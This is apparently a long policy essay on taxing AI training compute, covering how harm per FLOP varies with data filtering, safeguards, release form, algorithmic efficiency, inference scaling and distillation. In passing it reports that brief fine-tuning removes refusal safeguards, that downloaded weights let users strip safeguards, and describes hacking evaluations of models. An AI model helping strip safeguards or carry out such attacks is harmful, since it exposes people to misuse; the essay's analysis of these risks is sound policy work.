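In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to a controlled experiment by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, and varying only the text. One model trained on all of the text. For another, a program discarded every document that contained at least two of 6,178 terms associated with dangerous biology. This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training run, and the researchers repeated some of the remaining text to keep the number of tokens equal. A less strict variant used a small classifier late in training to keep harmless documents that the term search would have discarded.

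Each training run used about 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on 868 multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons, after removing questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.2 percent right and the filtered ones got 34 to 35 percent, while random guessing would get 25 percent. Filtering therefore cut the models' advantage over guessing by about half, with no visible loss in other subjects.

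A developer would owe $31,400 in compute tax for each of these runs. The most compute-intensive version of the filter uses another 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so a developer who used it would owe $262 more for the safer model.

Halving a model's dangerous knowledge does not necessarily halve the harm it can do, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An attacker who had the right papers would lose little, but the missing knowledge might stop one who didn't.

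A very small run can also make a model much more dangerous. Developers often train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing safeguards. At the batch size they used, 500 steps on a model of this size take about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, for which the tax is 67 cents. (The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps.)

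### What Moonshot took out of Kimi

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these cuts, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

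| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

The cuts reduced the number of tasks solved by about a tenth but doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Which figure is closer to the change in harm depends on whether attackers need the hardest tasks solved or only the easier ones.

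The difference between K3 and K3.1 Pro is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more compute spent on post-training, the adjustments made after the large initial run (pre-training). If a tax counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend for thresholds, the tax on both models would be the same, although one solves more than twice as many hacking tasks as the other.

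### Hosted or downloadable

A developer can keep a model on its own servers or publish the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. This choice doesn't affect training compute, but it may greatly change how much harm the model causes. A company that hosts its model can filter requests, close the accounts of people who misuse it and improve the safeguards later, but it can do very little about copies of a model whose weights it has published.

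If 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack and a hosted service stops 95 percent of them, 50 get help. If the same model can be downloaded and its users remove the safeguards, all 1,000 get help, so harm per FLOP is 20 times higher. The real ratio could be smaller, since many attackers lack the hardware to run a model with 3 trillion parameters, and others may get around the hosted service's filters.

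A tax on training is due before the developer has to decide how to release the model. By then the tax is a sunk cost, so it gives the developer no reason to choose the safer form of release.

### Ten small runs and one large one

A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much damage to the climate as one, but the harm from FLOP doesn't add up this way. Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^26, but they produce ten middling models instead of one powerful model. Under the scaling law used earlier, with b at 0.15, the large model has 29 percent less error above the floor than each of the small ones.

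That may be enough to turn a harmless model into a harmful one. The security company Irregular tests models on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. A few months later, the leading closed models began to solve some of the tasks.

Heim and Koessler caution that jumps like this can come from how researchers measure an ability, since a test that gives no credit for partial success hides gradual improvement. If an attack has 32 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack in about 3 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, it completes 52 percent. The underlying skill has improved smoothly, but the jump in harm is real in such cases because an attack harms its victim mainly when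 it is completed.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and does $100 million of expected harm. At a tax of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, the developer of a 10^26 FLOP model owes $100 million, which equals the expected harm. The developers of ten 10^25 FLOP models also owe $100 million in total, though their models do no harm. A lower rate would reduce the overcharge on the small models but would undercharge the large one.

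Nobody knows beforehand how much compute the ability will take, so expected harm rises more gradually, but still not in proportion to compute. If the ability is equally likely to appear between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP or between 10^26 and 10^27, each of these tenfold increases adds $50 million of expected harm. The second range contains ten times as many FLOP, so the right tax per FLOP there is a tenth as high.

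### The first developer and the tenth

Harm per FLOP also depends on the order in which companies train models. Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on AI training based on the model's size and the amount of data, and likened it to a carbon tax. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the first company to train a new generation of model adds a lot of risk, while each company that follows with a similar or weaker model adds less. The reader thought that taxing the training of another model like the early ChatGPT would hardly affect the risk of catastrophe once a far better model existed.

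The first training run to reach a new ability plausibly adds more harm than later runs of the same size, because its developer shows rivals what is possible, may reveal how to do it, and exposes the public to an ability nobody has prepared for. If the first of ten equal runs adds $100 million of expected harm and the other nine add $5 million each, the average is $14.5 million. By the formula 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of harm divided by its mean, a uniform tax at that level achieves only 21 percent of the gain from an ideal tax. One suggestion is to charge only models near the state of the art, with a levy that rises with their size.

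A surcharge on pioneers could easily target the wrong company, however, because followers give more people access. The first models to solve tasks in CyScenarioBench were closed, but Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, followed within months. People whom the closed companies had refused or banned could then get a similar ability for the first time and remove the safeguards, so Kimi K3 matters more for them than the closed models that came first.

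The objection also doesn't hold for every kind of danger. If a stolen model gives criminals an ability, stealing a second one adds little, but each developer can lose control of its own system. If each company has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 percent with one company and 9.6 percent with ten, so the tenth company adds nearly as much risk as the first.

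Moonshot's release policy fits the view that harm depends on what is already available. The company told Baptista that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released version scored below it. The filter may therefore have prevented more harm than the 9.5-point drop suggests, because attackers could already download a slightly better model. If DeepSeek had released nothing, the same Kimi model, trained with the same compute, would have added more risk.

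So the objection is right that runs using equal compute deserve different taxes, but the order in which developers finish doesn't alone determine which run should be taxed more. A tax authority would also need to know how each company planned to release its model and what its competitors were about to publish.

### Compute that does more good than harm

Some training runs may benefit third parties on balance, in which case the right tax on them is negative. Albrecht argues in Economic Forces that compute might deserve a subsidy, citing cheaper chips and later inventions. The article mentions drug discovery and medical imaging as activities that a tax would burden, not as externalities. The distinction matters because a patient who pays for a better scan has already paid for the benefit, whereas a vaccine also protects people who never bought it.

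Hacking ability can have spillover benefits too. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including neglected old systems. If a volunteer uses Kimi to fix a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who runs the program is safer. A thief could use the same ability to find the flaw, so the balance of benefit and harm may depend on which of them looks first.

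A uniform tax on compute works very poorly when some uses do harm and others do good. Suppose two uses respond equally to price, but one does $9 of harm per unit and the other does $5 of good. The best uniform tax is the average net harm, $2 per unit. It gains $16 on the harmful use and loses $12 on the beneficial one, for a net gain of $4. Taxing the harmful use at $9 and subsidising the beneficial one at $5 would gain $53, so the uniform tax achieves only about 8 percent of the possible gain. If the beneficial use did $9 of good per unit, the best uniform tax would be zero, even though the harmful use would do as much harm as before.

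Albrecht's distrust of externality arguments applies equally to claims that AI's benefits cancel its dangers. To find the right tax rate, a government has to count possible benefits as well as harms, but the possibility of benefits doesn't show that the average tax should be negative.

### The case for the largest models

A supporter of the tax could reply that most of these comparisons are irrelevant. Legislators could regulate genome models separately, and a language model with 7 billion parameters is far below any threshold now in force. The tax could apply only to general-purpose models above, say, 10^25 FLOP. Developers mostly train these models on similar text with similar methods, and the models can do many of the same things, so harm per FLOP might vary much less among them. If the typical spread were a factor of 2, a uniform tax would achieve 62 percent of the ideal gain, which is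 respectable for a proxy.

This is the best defence of a flat rate, and Heim and Koessler also confine their main argument to general-purpose models. But they don't claim that the spread among those models is small enough for a tax, and tests of Kimi K3 suggest it may not be. American and British government evaluators had K3 attack a simulated corporate network. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of 41 tasks, K3 never took full control of a browser component, while the best comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

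These gaps in ability might partly reflect gaps in compute, in which case they would not count against the tax. The effect of safeguards, however, is unrelated to compute. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack systems. The stronger American models may therefore do less harm per FLOP than K3, or more if their safeguards are easy to evade. The test scores alone don't show which.

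Restricting the tax to the largest models also makes it less necessary. The reader who criticised Sammet and Wale argued that a carbon tax is attractive because it coordinates a huge number of emitters. The reader estimated that probably fewer than five companies could realistically win the race to build human-level AI, and perhaps no more than 20 could meaningfully advance the technology. With so few companies, a government could examine each model separately and consider how it is released and what safeguards it has. A flat tax becomes more useful if the number of large models grows into the hundreds, but those models would probably also be more varied.

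### How to measure the spread

There appears to be no accepted estimate of harm per FLOP or of how widely it varies. Part of the difficulty, which Faivre and Cen explain in discussing cyberattacks, is forecasting which abilities people will exploit and who will exploit them. To judge the proxy, though, experts would only need to estimate how many times as dangerous one model is as another and divide that by the ratio of their training compute.

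A good estimate of how much harm per FLOP differs between training runs would require the compute used to train each model, with post-training counted separately. It would also require results from the same tests of dangerous abilities for every model, both with the safeguards on and after a serious attempt to remove them. Companies would have to disclose how many people use each model and on what terms. Investigators of attacks and accidents would have to record which model was involved and whether the attacker could have done the same without it. These records would be most useful for common harms like fraud and hacking, and of little help with catastrophes that have never happened.

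Modest differences in several of these factors can combine to produce a large spread. The table uses invented sizes for these differences, and assumes that the factors vary independently and that harm per FLOP follows the lognormal pattern described earlier.

| Sources of variation among models | Combined spread | Share of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ability per FLOP (factor of 2) | Factor of 2.0 | 62% |
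| Also safeguards (factor of 2) | Factor of 2.7 | 38% |
| Also form of release (factor of 3) | Factor of 4.4 | 11% |

The factors may not be independent. The spread in harm per FLOP is smaller if developers put the strongest safeguards on their most capable models, because the differences partly cancel, and larger if they release those models most freely.

More experiments like *Deep Ignorance* could vary the data, the safeguards or the training method one at a time while holding FLOP fixed. Other groups could afford to run them, since O'Brien and colleagues did all their pre-training under a computing contract worth $476,000. It would be harder to know whether the results held for a model trained with 3,000 times as much compute.

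## How gains in algorithmic efficiency erode a tax on compute

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much compute as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A flat tax per FLOP would be about the same for both models.

If more capable models are more dangerous, harm per FLOP varies from year to year as well as from model to model. A tonne of a given fuel releases the same amount of CO2 whenever it is burned, but developers need less and less training compute to reach a given capability as researchers find better algorithms and data. Because of these gains in algorithmic efficiency, a fixed tax per FLOP charges less each year for the same capability.

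### Measuring a gain in efficiency

Researchers describe these gains in terms of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If developers need only a ninth as much compute as they did in the base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. An ordinary compute tax applies only to the 10^25 FLOP.

The simplest way to estimate the gain is to choose a test score and find successive models that reached it with less compute. If the first model to reach the score used 10^25 FLOP and another used 2 × 10^24 a year later, efficiency improved fivefold in that year. Many developers keep their compute secret, so there are usually only a handful of models to compare at each score, and one unusual pair can give an absurd rate. Ho's example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly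 with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that monthly rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits one statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law in which loss falls as a language model gets more parameters and more training tokens, and lets each parameter and each token count for more every year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply. For example, if better methods doubled the value of a parameter every 24 months and the value of a token every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

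"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Later writers usually round this to a threefold gain per year. The estimate covers only pre-training.

Most tests become too easy within a few years, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into a single capability scale for 179 models. They then assumed that

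capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one training recipe. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. To keep capability constant while b rises by 0.297, a developer can reduce ln(training compute) by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means using about a sixth as much compute. The answer depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain per year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain at all) to 50.

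### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

Researchers can also retrain old designs and compare them directly with new ones, which has given lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. When they extrapolated to typical large runs of 2023 and added other innovations, they got a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year (2.23 in an earlier version of the paper). For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been about 20-fold. The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters.

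Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured rate of efficiency gains depends on the model chosen for comparison. The same series of modern models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM and not at all against an ordinary transformer. A law that taxed effective compute would have to specify a reference model as well as a base year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of a typical public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text produced a 12-fold gain over the six years, and better recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain. The newest recipe and text together improved on the oldest pair by only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think this understates progress at the largest developers, partly because their runs stopped at 10^19 FLOP and some innovations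 help only in much larger runs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. For each level of a capability index, Aaron Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least compute. A weighted average of the slopes gives an efficiency gain of about 60-fold a year, while the median gives 16-fold. Scher's own estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

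These figures measure how fast developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Catching up looks easy if the first model to reach that capability was trained inefficiently. One critic said this of Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, arguing that their developers used more compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those two models, Scher's average drops to 44 but the median stays at 16, so this inefficiency explains only a small part of the result. Newer models may also do better on popular tests because their developers prepared them for those tests.

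The speed of catching up is still the most relevant measure for a tax on existing capabilities, because it determines what the next developer pays to reproduce them. It includes savings from post-training and from learning from an older model's outputs, and these savings reduce the tax just as a better algorithm does.

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter, counting all training, was a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency per year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, later pooled four earlier results into a much lower estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gave the most weight to the cost of running models, where efficiency has improved about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025,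 according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

None of these estimates measures dangerous abilities directly, and progress may be uneven across abilities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that models achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, the limits they fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. To know how fast its tax was eroding, a government would need this kind of comparison for hacking or biology, since an average over general tests could overstate or understate the erosion.

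### A million-dollar tax after three years

At the illustrative rate of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, the tax on training a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today is $1 million. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, the same capability takes 10^24/g^n FLOP after n years, and the tax falls to $1 million/g^n. To keep charging $1 million, the government would have to multiply the rate by g^n.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Tax on the same capability after three years | Rise in the rate needed over two years |
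|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | $258,000 | 2.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | $108,000 | 4.4-fold |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | $64,000 | 6.3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | $37,000 | 9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | $4,600 | 36-fold |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | 10-fold | $1,000 | 100-fold |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60-fold | $4.63 | 3,600-fold |

Even at the lowest estimate, the tax loses three quarters of its value in three years. The spread between the estimates is almost as serious a problem as this erosion. Under Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold gains a year, the rate should rise between 4-fold and 2,500-fold over two years. A government that assumed a tenfold annual gain would raise it 100-fold, which could be up to 25 times too much or too little. The corresponding adjustment for a carbon tax is about 2 percent a year.

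The tax on a given capability need not stay constant, because another copy of an old model adds little risk once anyone can download a better one. Erosion does no harm if the risk from a capability falls as fast as its cost. But some abilities, probably including help with making a biological weapon, stay dangerous after they become cheap. Ho warns that if efficiency improves quickly, novices could afford to train a model with such an ability soon after the leading companies have one. The expected harm would then grow while the tax on each run shrank.

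Thresholds for safety rules erode in the same way. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an agreement between governments to forbid training above a certain amount of compute, and notes that they would have to lower the limit as efficiency improved. If a single consumer chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulating compute would probably become infeasible. A tax would become hard to collect sooner than that. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, a run that once needed 10,000 chips would need only ten of those chips for the same length of time, and a tax office would have to find those ten to collect $1,000.

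### Efficiency as success and as failure

If a factory responds to a carbon tax by buying a boiler that produces the same heat from half as much gas, it emits half as much CO2, and its tax bill falls by half because it does half as much harm. If a developer responds to a compute tax by finding a way to train an equally capable model with half as many FLOP, its bill also falls by half, but the model is probably just as dangerous.

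What matters to the developer is the price of effective compute:

price of effective compute = (market price of a FLOP + tax per FLOP) / gain in efficiency

If a tax doubles the cost of a FLOP and developers respond by doubling their algorithmic efficiency, they can train the same models as before for the same money. They need only half as many FLOPs, so the government collects half as much as it expected.

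A tax on compute would increase the reward for finding methods that use less of it. At Heim and Koessler's estimated rental price of about 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP, a method that saves a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run is worth $7 million to its developer without the tax and $17 million with it. Once published or leaked, the method also lowers training costs for other developers, including those in countries without the tax. Such copying is a further benefit when the invention is a better boiler, but with AI it could mean that one country's tax makes dangerous models cheaper in another.

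Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want governments to encourage algorithmic efficiency. They argue that the cost of compute shuts universities and small companies out of AI, and that data centres use too much energy. Under their scheme, a government would give AI companies free annual allowances for the power they use to run models, and efficient companies could sell any they didn't need. The cap wouldn't cover training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting it would damage research.

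Bornstein and Bedi's main example of efficiency under pressure is the Chinese company DeepSeek. American export controls restricted its access to the best chips, and it responded with designs that use only part of the model for each token and compress some of the data the model keeps in memory. Bornstein and Bedi say the resulting models matched the leading ones at a fraction of their training and running costs. They also cite the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate and become more competitive.

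DeepSeek's example is encouraging for access and energy use, but worrying for a government that wants fewer dangerous models, because scarce compute can lead to better methods instead of weaker models. It is a single case, though, and doesn't show how much a tax would add to the incentives companies already have to be efficient. Compute is expensive even without a tax, and Google cut its emissions per AI prompt more than 30-fold without an allowance scheme to reward it.

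Bornstein and Bedi also prove that their scheme reduces the number of FLOP companies use, but the proof doesn't involve any gain in efficiency. They assume that a company's error falls with the number of FLOP x as 1/x^k, and that each FLOP costs a. A company that minimises the sum of error and cost uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOP. If each FLOP also uses up an allowance worth b, the company uses (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always less. With k equal to 1 and b equal to 3a, it uses half as many FLOP and its error doubles. The company in this model saves compute by accepting worse performance. If developers responded to a training tax in that way, the tax would reduce capability as intended. In the DeepSeek case, developers found better methods instead. A government can't tell from the number of FLOP alone whether a developer has accepted worse performance or found better methods.

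The proposal limits power, so a company whose chips use less energy per FLOP may perform more FLOP under the same allowance. This makes sense for saving energy but would be counterproductive in a policy meant to restrain the most capable models.

Bornstein and Bedi worry, on safety grounds, that only a few rich companies could build human-level AI and that nobody would then be able to check their power. Cheaper AI would help with that problem, but it would also make misuse easier and increase the number of developers who could lose control of a powerful system. Wider access would mostly worsen the harms that this tax is supposed to price.

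Tadepalli comes to nearly the opposite policy. The paper models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without any more chips. For this to happen, AI has to become able to do more kinds of research and also has to become more efficient at the kinds it can already do. Efficiency was the bottleneck in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli concludes that rules meant to slow frontier AI could put slowing efficiency ahead of slowing capability. A tax that rewards efficiency would push the other way. (The efficiency in Tadepalli's model is that of running AI systems, not training them, but methods like DeepSeek's improve both.)

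### Small developers and large runs

Supporters of the tax can point out that better algorithms don't help every developer equally. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency gains grow with the size of a training run. If so, small developers have seen efficiency improve by only about 30 percent a year, and they will take longer to reach a dangerous capability than a threefold annual gain suggests. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on the growth of compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress. In that case, a tax high enough to hold back the largest runs would also slow the efficiency gains that erode it.

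This is a serious point, but it rests mainly on a comparison between two designs, the newer of which dates from 2017. Better data may show the opposite pattern. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selected text helps small models more than large ones, because a large model can learn from almost anything. Scher's lines also fall steeply for models from 2024 and 2025, which suggests that models have been catching up quickly at the scales that matter now.

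The largest developers use efficiency gains to get more capability rather than to save compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, by which more people can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, by which everyone gets more capability for the same money. The biggest investors reach a new capability first and have moved on to something better by the time others can afford it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, while efficiency improved two- to sixfold.

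The tax base from the largest training runs is therefore growing. At one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, the tax on the largest run would rise from $100 million for 10^26 FLOP to $12.5 billion after three years of fivefold annual growth, if the tax didn't slow that growth. So revenue wouldn't vanish, but the tax might not keep up with the harm. With a threefold annual gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 3,375-fold in three years, while the tax grows 125-fold. If harm is proportional to effective compute, the share of the harm covered by the tax falls to a 27th of its initial level. If each tenfold increase in effective compute instead adds a fixed amount of harm, the tax grows faster than the harm and eventually becomes too high.

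If a tax stopped training compute from growing, AI capability would still improve at more than half its recent pace, according to a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year on their scale if compute stayed constant, compared with 0.55 points at the actual frontier. Progress could be slower than this if Gundlach and colleagues are right that efficiency gains depend on bigger training runs.

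### Falling hardware prices

A fixed tax per FLOP becomes heavier in one respect, because it makes up a larger part of the cost of training as chips get cheaper. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The table follows one capability for three years, assuming an initial chip cost of 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP and a threefold annual gain in efficiency.

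| | At the start | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed | 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Cost of chips | $700,000 | $7,700 |
| Tax | $1,000,000 | $37,000 |
| Total | $1,700,000 | $45,000 |

The tax rises from 1.4 times the cost of the chips to 4.8 times. Companies would have a stronger reason than before to spend their next dollar on something other than compute, so the tax could still restrain the total amount of training even though they would pay less tax to reach a given capability.

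A criminal group with $50,000, however, could not have afforded to train this model at the start, but now it can, even after paying the full tax. If the model's expected harm is still $1 million, the tax covers less than 4 percent of it.

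## Shifting computation out of the taxed category

Better algorithms lower the tax on a given capability by reducing the total computation it takes. A developer can also pay less tax while computing as much as before, or more, by shifting computation to uses the tax doesn't cover. It can let a finished model reason for longer, buy better data, or train on the answers of somebody else's model.

### When one of several inputs costs more

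A company trying to get a given result at the lowest cost spends its next dollar on whichever input adds most to that result. When a tax makes one input more expensive, the company uses less of it and more of the others. The government therefore has to tax the right input, as in the choice between taxing water and taxing nitrogen in lettuce farming.

Suppose a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by its inference compute, and its developer spends the same amount on each. At Heim and Koessler's rental price of 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP, the illustrative tax of one dollar raises the price of training compute to $1.70, which is 2.43 times the untaxed price. The cheapest way to keep the same ability is then to divide training compute by √2.43, about 1.56, and multiply inference compute by the same factor. This cuts training compute by 36 percent.

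The developer's costs rise by 56 percent, compared with 71 percent under its original plan, so it may settle for a somewhat weaker model. But a government that judged the tax by the fall in training compute would overestimate how much the tax had reduced risk.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI made a shift like this in 2025 without any tax. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop between successive models in the series. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, so a tax on training FLOP would have charged more for the less capable model.

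Until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found new ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that these methods allow roughly ten times less pre-training for the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can spend $20 million and $2 million instead. A tax in proportion to FLOP would be about nine times higher on the first plan. (These are round numbers to show the size of the saving, not OpenAI's accounts.)

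OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken too much time and too many experiments while it was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

OpenAI saved compute on GPT-5's final training run, but its spending on compute for research and development (R&D) grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Under a tax on final runs, OpenAI would have owed less while its total research compute rose.

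Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training in cost. That forecast looks right. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The FLOP total can't be calculated from the number of GPUs alone, but if each sustained 10^15 FLOP per second for 90 days, the run took about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is close to the 10^27 that Transformer says GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old trend. OpenAI's more capable models probably take more compute to train again, at least until the next change of method.

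### Paying for thought instead of training

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, tries different approaches and checks its work before it answers. Each extra token takes more FLOP, so the answer improves with inference compute, without further training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) estimates that ten times more inference compute helps about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. The gains are largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked objectively.

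In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times its usual inference compute to match one trained with 10^27. If the smaller model has 100 billion parameters, an ordinary 500-token answer takes 10^14 FLOP, and one produced with long reasoning takes 10^18.

| | Small model, long reasoning | Large model, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
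| Chips for training | $700,000 | $700 million |
| Tax on training | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Chips per answer | 70 cents | Less than 1 cent |

The tax raises the number of answers at which the large model becomes the cheaper choice from about one billion to 2.4 billion. A company with hundreds of millions of users would pass either figure quickly, so it would still train the large model. Someone who wants 1,000 good answers about how to break into a network would spend $700 on the small model.

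The example is at the optimistic end. If each tenfold increase in inference is worth only three times as much training, then using ten thousand times as much inference lets the small model match one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, not 10^27. Ord also thinks that reliance on inference reduces some dangers. Someone who steals such a model still has to pay to run it, so it is less useful for large-scale work. But misuse that needs only a few excellent answers, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon, becomes possible with more models.

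Shortly before the first of these reasoning models appeared, Heim and Koessler defended using training compute to select models for scrutiny, and Ord agrees that regulators need not abandon it. The most capable models will probably still need a lot of training, and they also benefit from longer reasoning. Ord was more pessimistic about threshold rules in an earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. One remedy Ord considers is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to reason at length, although this would complicate the rules.

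Even if a threshold still works, the tax on training the small model in the table would be $1 million whether its users run it normally or with 10,000 times the usual compute.

### Teachers and students

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend that regulators allow for distillation reducing the training compute a developer needs by up to about tenfold. With a teacher trained on 10^26 FLOP, a student might then need only 10^25 FLOP to reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. If the tax applies only to the student's training compute, the student's developer owes $10 million instead of $100 million.

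Adding the teacher's training compute would raise the student's bill to $110 million. But ten students of the same teacher would together pay the tax on its training ten times, after the teacher's developer had already paid it once. The law could instead count only the FLOP that the teacher used to write the student's training text, but that is far too little to matter. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens and the teacher had a trillion parameters (both invented figures), writing them took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the tax would be $26,000.

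Carbon accounting avoids this problem because a carbon atom burns only once. A government that taxes coal at the mine doesn't need to track who later uses the steel made with that coal. But developers can use one trained teacher model to produce any number of student models. The tax on a student model should equal the harm it adds, which neither its own training FLOP nor the teacher's measures.

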